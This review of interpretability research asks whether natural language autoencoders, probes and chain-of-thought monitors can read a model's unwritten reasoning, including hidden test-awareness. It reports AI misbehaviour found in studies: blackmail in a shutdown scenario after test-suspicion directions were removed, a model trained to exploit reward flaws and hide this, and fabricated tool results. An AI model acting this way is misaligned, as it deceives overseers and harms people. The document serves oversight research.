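Researchers have tested whether NLA descriptions contain a model's reasoning when it solves a problem in a single forward pass, with no written steps. They used public NLAs for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, and about 900 competition problems. Roughly two thirds of the problems came from American middle-school contests and the rest from Hungarian high-school contests.

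The prompt contained ten solved examples, stated the new problem five times, and required an immediate answer. The NLA described one hidden state, at the last position before the answer and about two thirds of the way through the layers.

Claude Opus 4.7 graded each description on seven points: the model's answer, the correct answer, the problem, the method, the intermediate values, whether the reasoning led to the model's answer, and any mistake that explained a wrong answer. The researchers used the median of five gradings. Agreement between gradings was 0.985 for answers (where 1 is perfect), but only 0.594 for intermediate values and 0.517 for mistakes.

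Gemma solved only 15% of all the problems and Llama 18%, so the researchers focused on the 123 easiest, of which each model solved 45. The Qwen2.5 NLA was much less informative than the other two.

| What the description contained | Gemma, correct | Gemma, wrong | Llama, correct | Llama, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the model's answer | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| Singled out that answer | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
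| At least hinted at reasoning behind it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Resembled a chain of thought | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

In one of the best cases, Gemma had to find the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). The description included the formula for a slope, the fraction 14/7 and the answer, 2. Most descriptions were messier and gave several candidate answers about equal prominence, so they mentioned Gemma's correct answers twice as often as they singled them out.

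A missing answer isn't necessarily an NLA error. In a tentative check, linear probes predicted the first token of Gemma's answer about 80% of the time at the last layer. At the layer the NLA reads, they did no better than always guessing "1", which was right 35% of the time. The model may not have computed its answer by that layer.

### Why wrong answers are more telling

A decoder that recovers an easy problem from a hidden state can often solve it by itself. If the model was also right, the decoder's invented solution will lead to the model's answer and look like a successful readout. A correct solution won't lead to the model's answer when the model was wrong, so the decoder has to read the model's error from the hidden state or guess it.

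Gemma was asked how many three-digit numbers have digits that are prime, distinct and in increasing order, and it answered 10. The correct answer is 4, because each number uses three of the four prime digits (2, 3, 5 and 7). The description referred to the number of ways to choose 3 from 5, which is 10. This was the only one of Gemma's 78 wrong answers in the easier set whose description resembled a chain of thought.

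Written reasoning would be a poor reference for this description. If researchers let Gemma write out its work, it might well list the four digits and get the right answer. They would then count "choose 3 from 5" as an error, although it explains the answer Gemma gave without writing out its work.

The difference between right and wrong answers in the table is what we would expect if the NLAs were confabulating. It could also arise because the models guessed on problems they couldn't solve, which would leave no reasoning to find, or because correct answers are easier to read. The researchers tested the last explanation on the full set by looking only at descriptions from which a reader could predict Gemma's answer. Of these, 27% were reasonably coherent when the answer was right, compared with 1 of 26 when it was wrong, so easier reading doesn't explain the difference.

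An oracle for Qwen3 gave clearer signs of confabulation. When it received the hidden states from the problem's text, it wrote convincing solutions with the correct answer, and it did so about as often when Qwen3 had got the problem badly wrong. Without those states, it still gave the right formula and answer (105) for a problem about handcuffing an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs, but its fluent solution described sorting eight people into four couples.

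A description may explain a wrong answer and still not have come from the hidden state. One problem asks for the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. The answer is 6, but Gemma gave 561. According to the description, Gemma was looking for the smallest composite number that is a pseudoprime, in connection with Carmichael numbers. The smallest Carmichael number is 561.

Claude Opus 4.7 guessed the same mistake from the problem and the wrong answer, so this may not be a real discovery. The researchers removed the mistake from the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to Gemma's hidden state. Gemma then gave the correct answer, 6. But vectors made in the same way from other problems also corrected this answer 17% of the time, so some of the effect may come simply from disturbing a wrong answer.

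Reconstruction scores couldn't rule out invention either. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 make up descriptions from the problem statements and ten example descriptions, without access to the hidden states. A single made-up description usually reconstructed the hidden state less well than the real one, so the real descriptions may contain some extra information. But their advantage was small enough that the best of ten made-up descriptions did as well.

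The NLAs were also too imprecise to track small details. The researchers varied the price in one problem about how many cans of soup a dollar can buy. Across these versions, all three NLAs had an FVE below zero, meaning the average hidden state was a better estimate than the reconstruction. Gemma's descriptions still carried some information about the price, while Qwen's seemed to carry none.

### Identifying a hidden state and describing it

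Two papers from October 2026 argue that these problems follow from the NLA objective itself. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a description can identify a hidden state and still be wrong about what the state does. Its example describes a state as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as "the model deciding to soften bad news". The reconstructor may need only the part about the words, in which case the part about softening bad news could be false without affecting the score.

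They also reinterpret the deletion experiment. False claims about a related topic helped reconstruction more than those about an unrelated one, as we would expect if the score depends on closeness to the right topic rather than truth. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the experiment didn't test claims about what the model was doing.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that a reconstruction score can't guarantee that the words mean what a reader takes them to mean. Suppose the verbalizer swapped "California" and "Texas" in every description, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reading. The reconstructions wouldn't change, but a person reading the descriptions would mistake California for Texas and Texas for California.

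The proof shows that such a private code is possible, but trained NLAs seem to use mostly ordinary English. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the NLAs' descriptions, shuffled the points and translated them into French, the FVE dropped only slightly. False claims written in ordinary English are a more practical concern.

Denamganaï cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner that supports this. They first trained one NLA on implausible descriptions and another on ordinary ones. After full training, the two NLAs had almost the same FVE, at 0.68 and 0.70, but a language model judged only 0.7% of the first NLA's claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the second's. Even the second NLA's share had fallen from 21% during reinforcement learning. This decline is worse than the result in the Claude models, where Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed flat,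 though the measures differ and Zhang and Turner used a much smaller model.

Denamganaï also measured how much NLA descriptions help a reader. For about 95 conversations with each of two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B, a language model wrote short true accounts and up to eight false versions of each that changed one or two details. A second language model had to pick the true account using only the NLA description.

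Some lineups reveal the answer on their own, so Denamganaï repeated the test with descriptions from other conversations. For Qwen, readers scored 0.563 with the wrong description and 0.615 with the right one, where 1 is perfect. The right description closed 12% of the gap between the wrong-description score and a perfect score, compared with about 26% for Gemma. Giving readers the conversation itself closed almost all of the gap. Readers of Qwen's descriptions did far better when the false accounts came from other conversations, so the descriptions identified the conversation but conveyed few of its details.

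The hidden state came from a single token near the end of the conversation, so it may never have contained some of those details. A linear probe closed only 17% of the gap for Qwen. The conversation's near-perfect score is also partly due to the filtering of the false accounts, which was done by a model that had read the conversation.

A second experiment avoids this problem because the task is to determine whether a hint caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. The model answered without writing any reasoning. In some cases the hint had changed the answer, and in the control cases it pointed to the option the model had already chosen.

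A linear probe on the hidden state could tell the two kinds of case apart, with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.87 depending on the model and the questions. The hidden state therefore contained the information, but the verbalizer left it out. None of the NLA descriptions mentioned a hint, and they closed no more than 8% of the gap for any reader. The test covered only one token position, so a description at another position might have mentioned the hint.

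### Possible remedies

One response is to improve reconstruction, and the researchers who ran the math test suggest that NLAs could read several tokens or layers at once. If the FVE across versions of the soup problem rose well above zero, the descriptions would have to contain information about the price. The researchers also suggest having another model paraphrase each description before it reaches the reconstructor, to keep that information readable. Neither change would stop an NLA from adding false sentences that happen to improve reconstruction.

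Developers could also penalize false claims directly during training. A language model can check claims about the input against the text, but claims about the model's processing are much harder to check. A verbalizer could therefore learn to describe the text accurately while still inventing the processing steps.

Šekrst and Geld want a description to make predictions that would fail if the description were false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came close to this with the couplet about the carrot. They changed the description's references to rabbits into references to mice and altered the hidden state by the method used in the Carmichael example. Claude Opus 4.6 then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" in many of its completions, though the change worked only about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words pick out a state that affects the output, but point out that the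 evidence comes from the intervention, not the reconstruction score.

A decoder could also write a short passage intended to put the original model into a state similar to the one being decoded, rather than a description of that state. A researcher would check the passage by running it through the model once and comparing the two states. This check needs no trained reconstructor, so the decoder would have none with which to develop a private code.

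The original prompt would pass this check perfectly, so the decoder's best strategy would be to reconstruct it through text inversion, unless the rules excluded passages that resemble the prompt. For the Ride question, the decoder might write about Yosemite, Hollywood and the Gold Rush. If these passages produced hidden states closer to the original than similar passages about Texas did, that would support the interpretation that the original hidden state represents California. Showing that the model used California to reach the answer "Sacramento" would still require an intervention.

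## From what a model writes to what it leaves unsaid

A readout is most useful when the model hasn't written the content down, because otherwise anyone could find it in the text. But researchers can check a readout against the text only when the model has written the content down. Relying on those checks for unwritten content therefore requires the fourth premise, that accuracy on written content carries over.

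### What a score on written cases leaves open

Suppose researchers build a probe to detect when a model suspects it is being tested. In 60 of 1,000 responses, the model writes down this suspicion, and the probe flags 54 of them. In another 20, the model has the suspicion but doesn't write it down.

The probe's recall, the share of real cases it finds, is 90% on the written cases. Its overall recall could be anywhere from 54/80 (67.5%), if it misses all the unwritten cases, to 74/80 (92.5%), if it finds them all. Collecting more written cases wouldn't narrow this range, because its width is the unwritten share of the cases, here 20/80, or 25 percentage points.

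The probe's false alarms are also hard to count. Suppose it flags 30 of the 940 responses in which the model wrote nothing about a test. Someone who graded the probe against the text would count all 30 as errors, but up to 20 could be correct. So between 64% and 88% of the probe's 84 flags are correct.

In practice, nobody would know that there were 20 unwritten cases, and there could be far more. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) compared explicit influences on a model with implicit ones. It ran five text monitors, each with a different combination of judge model and prompt, on the same written reasoning. In one setting, at least one monitor detected the influence in 88% of explicit cases but only 27% of implicit ones. In another, the figures were 62% and 21%.

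If the models wrote about an influence in only 27% of cases, a probe that detected the influence in all of those cases could still have an overall recall as low as 27%.

### Why unwritten content may be different

What a model writes is a biased sample of what it represents, and the bias could favor content that is easy to detect. For example, the model may write down a strong suspicion and omit a faint one. If researchers set a probe's threshold using the strong cases, the probe would then miss the faint ones.

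The model may also store the two kinds of content differently. In one experiment from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a Claude model read a passage in British spelling. When asked for the next word, it predicted "colour", so it was using the dialect. Yet the dialect's name appeared among the Jacobian lens's top words at few or no positions. When the model was asked to name the dialect instead, the name appeared at several positions in the same passage. The same pattern held for register, tone and grammatical number.

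If researchers validated the lens on passages where the model was about to name the dialect, they would overestimate how well it works on other passages. A probe may do better on those other passages. In the paper, researchers built a probe for past tense and removed the part of its signal that the lens could read. On real past-tense sentences, the probe's output rose by about six standard deviations, while "past" stayed low in the lens's ranking.

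Content that a model has to hold back may also be most readable at different layers from content it writes. The same paper gave a model sentences that implied a concept, such as one that mentioned croissants and the Louvre to imply France, and asked it to name a country the sentence was not describing. Removing the concept's lens direction from an early group of middle layers made the model wrongly name the concept about five times as often, but had almost no effect on its ability to name the concept when asked to.

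Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, report something similar for models trained to keep a secret word. They trained their NLA on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, but for six of the twenty words, the NLA revealed the secret more reliably from an earlier layer's hidden state. A researcher who picks the layer where readouts best match the text may therefore pick the wrong layer for unwritten content.

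### Labels from repeated runs

Running a model many times can reveal things that don't appear in its written reasoning. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues used this approach to label most of the nine tasks in their testbed. One task uses Gemma 3 27B, and the others use Qwen3-32B.

A single chain of thought makes a poor label because what the model writes next depends partly on chance. In one paper's example, a tool has to predict whether a model picking a random number from 1 to 100 will choose 50 or lower. If the model does so 70% of the time, a tool that correctly detects this tendency will still be wrong on 30% of runs.

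The researchers therefore label the model's tendency. In one task, a tool has to predict whether Qwen will soon stop reasoning. They generate 50 continuations from the same point and label that point "yes" if at least 45 of them stop after 20 to 60 tokens, or "no" if at least 45 run past 200 tokens. They discard all other points, which makes the labels reliable but leaves the test without any cases where the model could go either way.

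To find out whether a hint influenced an answer, the researchers run the model 50 times with the hint and 50 times without. The hint says that a Stanford professor favors a certain option, which is always the correct one. In earlier versions, where the hint could be wrong, text monitors reached an AUC above 0.96, often just by checking whether the model's answer was correct.

These labels describe the question better than any single response to it. Suppose a model agrees with a user's opinion in 10% of runs when the user doesn't state it and in 50% when the user does. About one in five of the agreeing responses in the second case would have agreed even if the user hadn't stated the opinion, and the label can't show which ones. The researchers adjust their scores to allow for this.

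| What the tool has to judge | Source of the label | Result outside the training domain |
|---|---|---|
| Will the model soon stop reasoning? | 50 continuations | Probes did very well, text monitors worse than chance |
| Will Gemma use a command to delete itself? | 30 continuations | Two of the three kinds of probe did best |
| Will this reasoning raise or lower the model's stated confidence? | 15 runs with the reasoning forced, 100 without | All methods near chance |
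| Did the user's opinion sway the answer? | 50 runs with it, 50 without | Probes and monitors fell to chance |
| Did the professor's hint sway the answer? | 50 runs with it, 50 without | An attention probe did best |
| Is this answer unusual for the model? | At least 200 runs | Most methods near chance |
| Is this reasoning unusually long? | 200 runs | Monitors and an attention probe did best |
| How undecided is the model at this point? | Forced answers | All methods worse than guessing the average |
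| Which sentences can a summary omit? | Forced answers and next-sentence probabilities | No method did well (no separate domain) |

### How probes, text monitors and people compared

The text monitors were versions of GPT-5.2 that read the reasoning, some with a few labeled examples. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on word frequencies. For yes-or-no tasks, the main score is the share of "yes" cases a method gets right multiplied by the share of "no" cases it gets right. Guessing at random scores 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5), and always answering "yes" scores zero.

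The probes' lead on the first task looks so large because the monitors answered "yes" far too often. One version answered "yes" in every case, which scores zero even if the monitor can partly distinguish likely "yes" cases from unlikely ones. Versions that gave a confidence rating ranked the cases slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.60 to 0.62. The probes still had a real advantage, with an AUC above 0.90 even after training on other material.

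Some of that advantage came from having more training data. The probes for this task were trained on 46,160 examples, while the monitors were given a handful at most. The researchers say their results don't show that probes are better than language models for monitoring in general.

On the professor's hint, the ranking of the methods depended on the test questions.

| Method | Familiar domain | New domain |
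|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 without examples | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Attention probe | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The new domain was everyday physical tasks, such as removing marker from furniture. A researcher who tested only on the familiar domain would have chosen the monitor over the attention probe. But probes don't always generalize well. Probes for detecting the influence of a user's opinion did well on moral dilemmas but fell to chance on questions about whether Reddit comments were sarcastic.

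Tools can exploit shortcuts when labels come from repeated runs, too. Models tend to follow a user's opinion when they are unsure, so a tool could score well by detecting uncertainty instead of deference. On the sarcasm task, a baseline that used only the model's uncertainty, measured by forcing it to answer throughout its reasoning, reached an AUC of 0.83.

A later version of this work, *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, added human reviewers and monitors with optimized prompts. Both often did no better than chance. No method was best on every task, but a combination of all the methods beat the human reviewers on six of seven tasks. Human judgments are therefore a weak reference for these properties, even when reviewers have the whole chain of thought.

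These results support using hidden states where the text reveals little, but they don't directly test the fourth premise, because the researchers trained the probes on labels for the same property they later tested. A direct test would be to train a probe only on responses that acknowledge a hint, then apply it to responses where the hint changed the answer but the model didn't mention it. *Why2Speak* did something close to this on a small scale. The testbed's hint dataset has more than 2,000 responses labeled as following the hint, which is probably enough for a better version.

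### Auditing tests with outside answers

Bazzani and Mossing built three tests of whether an NLA can report things that Qwen3-8B doesn't state. None of the tests takes its labels from written reasoning.

In the test of latent knowledge, Qwen reads a blog post, a passage from an old book or an essay by a student of English. The NLA's descriptions must reveal the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essay writer's native language. The labels come from each collection's records. Qwen was better at naming these attributes from the NLA's descriptions than from the original text for almost all of the 32 ways of asking.

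This is a sensible check that Qwen couldn't readily report the information. But Claude Opus 4.8, using only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen was with either source, so the NLA may have made explicit what a better reader would have noticed in the text. That is still useful for finding out what Qwen represents, provided the NLA didn't recover some of the wording and infer the attribute itself.

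The second test is about whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer. Qwen receives 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. The hint caused the error if Qwen picks the marked option but answers correctly once the square is removed, and didn't if Qwen gives the same wrong answer either way. A judge reads the NLA's description of the final square and estimates whether the hint caused the error.

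Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used similar lists of questions, but they tested whether the marked options were correct, which a reader can work out from the text. The new version is about what Qwen would have done without the hint. A reader can't work that out from a description that only recovers the prompt, because both kinds of case contain the same misleading square. The 438 cases of each kind also match in difficulty.

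For the third test, Qwen has to look up a fact, a citation or a status with a tool that doesn't work. Bazzani and Mossing kept the tasks in which it reliably invented a result without admitting it. The judge then checked whether the NLA's descriptions of the invented text suggested that Qwen knew it was untrue. One description, for instance, mentioned "mock license records". The judge reached that verdict for only about 1% of descriptions of honest transcripts.

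We know the result was invented because the tool was broken, but this doesn't show that Qwen represented it as invented. An NLA that recovered the earlier tool failure could infer on its own that the result must be fake. A stricter control would use transcripts where the same tool fails at first and then returns a real result. Bazzani and Mossing also found that scores on this test varied greatly between training runs, so they didn't use it to compare versions of the NLA.

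### When more training makes the readout worse

Bazzani and Mossing tracked the other scores through 500 rounds of reinforcement learning, averaging over 12 runs. Every score improved sharply in the first 100 rounds. After that, the scores diverged, although the reconstructions kept improving.

| Test | After the first 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| Secret words, artificially added concepts | Kept improving for most of training |
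| Influence of a misleading hint, blogger's age | Stayed flat |
| Period of a book, method used on a math problem | Declined |

They suggest that the flat scores may be flat because the hidden states lack the information. This fits the finding in *Would this change your answer?* that tools of this kind did not help predict how changing the prompt would affect a model's answer. The declining scores are harder to explain that way, because descriptions from the same NLAs contained more of this information earlier in training. For these scores, they suspect that the descriptions had limited room and that training replaced useful content with details that helped reconstruction more.

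The math result has another possible explanation. Qwen had to answer immediately, so nobody knew what method it had used, and the judge accepted any plausible one. If the NLA had learned to invent fewer plausible methods, its score would also have dropped. The book period has a known answer, so the drop in that score is stronger evidence that the descriptions got worse.

Bazzani and Mossing also tried to reduce false claims by adding a reward for accuracy, for which Claude Opus 4.8 checked each description against the preceding text and four sampled continuations. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions contained fewer false claims, but apparently only because they had become vaguer. Using it only for the last 50 rounds made the descriptions more accurate without making them nearly as vague.

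However, the judge's instructions gave no credit or penalty for claims about the model's inner state, so the reward did not correct the claims an auditor would most want to rely on.

Their improved NLA combined this short final phase with input from 28 layers and from earlier positions in the text. It beat the original on most tests, but not on those for the influence of hints or the blogger's age, so progress on one kind of unwritten content doesn't guarantee progress on another.

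### Checking for unstated suspicion of a test

Nobody can observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so researchers at Anthropic changed things that should affect this belief and checked whether the readouts changed too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had their NLA describe hidden states at 50 random tokens of each response by Claude Opus 4.6. They counted a response as showing test awareness if a grader found a reference to a test in any of the 50 descriptions.

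By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. For comparison, the measure flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

The rule is sensitive to small errors. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, about 5% of responses would count as aware (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). A result slightly above 5% is therefore weak evidence by itself. Some descriptions also counted just for saying that the task matched the format of a known benchmark. A model could recognize the format without concluding that it was being tested, and an NLA could infer the format from recovered text.

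The second check made the prompts more realistic. For example, a formal chemistry question became a message from someone who had just run the experiment in a lab. On all eleven evaluations, awareness was the same or lower after the rewrite, though several differences were small enough to be noise. The rewrite also changes the prompt's style, so an NLA that only recovered style would show the same drop. Having a text-only reader rate how much each prompt resembles a test would show how much of the drop is due to style.

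The third check changed the model's hidden states but not the prompts, so prompt wording can't explain its results. The researchers computed the difference between hidden states for a prompt that announced a test and a similar prompt that didn't. Adding this difference to the hidden states while the model responded raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered awareness. But the researchers had put a signal for "test" into the same hidden states that the NLA then read. The result therefore shows that the NLA can detect such a signal, which may be stronger than the model's own suspicion.

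The rewrites and the added vector partly make up for each other's weaknesses, since the rewrites add no artificial signal and the vector leaves the prompt unchanged. I find both results hard to explain if the NLA is insensitive to the model's suspicion that it is being tested. But the results don't show how often a given description is right, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the measure is useful for comparing conditions but not for estimating how strongly the model believes it is in a test.

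*Verbalizable Representations* also checked whether the suspicion affected behavior, using a scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Before the model had written anything, the Jacobian lens returned "fake" and "fictional" at some points in the prompt. The researchers collected about thirty such words and removed their lens directions from the model's middle layers.

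The share of responses in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. In most of the other responses, the model still refused on ethical grounds.

The drop from 71% to 3% is partly a result of the method, because the lens picks out directions that make the model more likely to say these words. The rise in blackmail doesn't follow from the method in this way, and it is the best evidence here that the readouts captured something that affected the model's decisions. The main comparison is with unmodified runs, so removing thirty unrelated words would be a useful control for general disruption. The model also wrote about its suspicion in most of the unmodified runs, so the experiment provides weaker evidence about suspicion it would have kept out of the text.

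Training data can provide a check that doesn't rely on the model's text or on an intervention. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model switched languages, and even before the word "vodka", the only plausible cue in the user's message. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training data, and they later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

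They also tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in its reward system and to hide this. The model had learned about the flaws from documents describing a fictional Oxford study. Using the NLA, auditing agents could work out the hidden motive without access to the training data, and some of the NLA's descriptions named the study.

Here the right answer is known, and the model was trained to conceal it. But the researchers built the NLA from a copy of the same model, so its weights also contained knowledge of the study. The NLA may have drawn on that knowledge in its descriptions, as oracles sometimes do. An NLA built from a version that had never seen the documents would be a cleaner test, although it might lack the knowledge to put the motive into words. The layer also mattered, since an NLA trained on a layer two thirds of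 the way through the model described individual biases but not the idea that connected them.

### As models write less of their reasoning

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey presents these findings as a reason to develop tools that read hidden states. They also make those tools harder to check against a model's written reasoning.

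In the earlier example, the model wrote down 60 of its 80 suspicions. Suppose a newer model also has 80 but writes down only 20, and the probe detects 18 of those. The probe's recall on written cases is still 90%, but its overall recall could be anywhere from 22.5% to 97.5%, depending on how many of the 60 unwritten suspicions it detects. Its recall on the older model wouldn't help much, because the newer model may represent the same content differently.

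As models improve, their written reasoning will also remain a good reference only on harder and harder problems. A lens is poorly suited to these problems because their intermediate steps seldom fit in one word.

Researchers can measure this shift directly. *The NCRI domains* describes nocot-bench, which tests how much reasoning a model can do in one pass without a chain of thought. The benchmark uses a Rasch model, with an allowance for guessing, to fit a single ability score to results at 76 levels of difficulty across 19 domains. In a Rasch model, the chance of success depends on the gap between ability and problem difficulty. Its creators conclude that Astra can do "a concerning amount" of reasoning without a chain of thought.

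Such a score could show at which difficulty levels a model still needs to write out its reasoning, and so where that text is still a useful reference. At easier levels, the program that generates the problems could record the correct intermediate results, as *Reading Between the Dots* does for its narrower set of tasks. Those results would provide labels for arithmetic or a chain of facts, but not for a suspicion or a hidden motive, which no problem generator can specify in advance.
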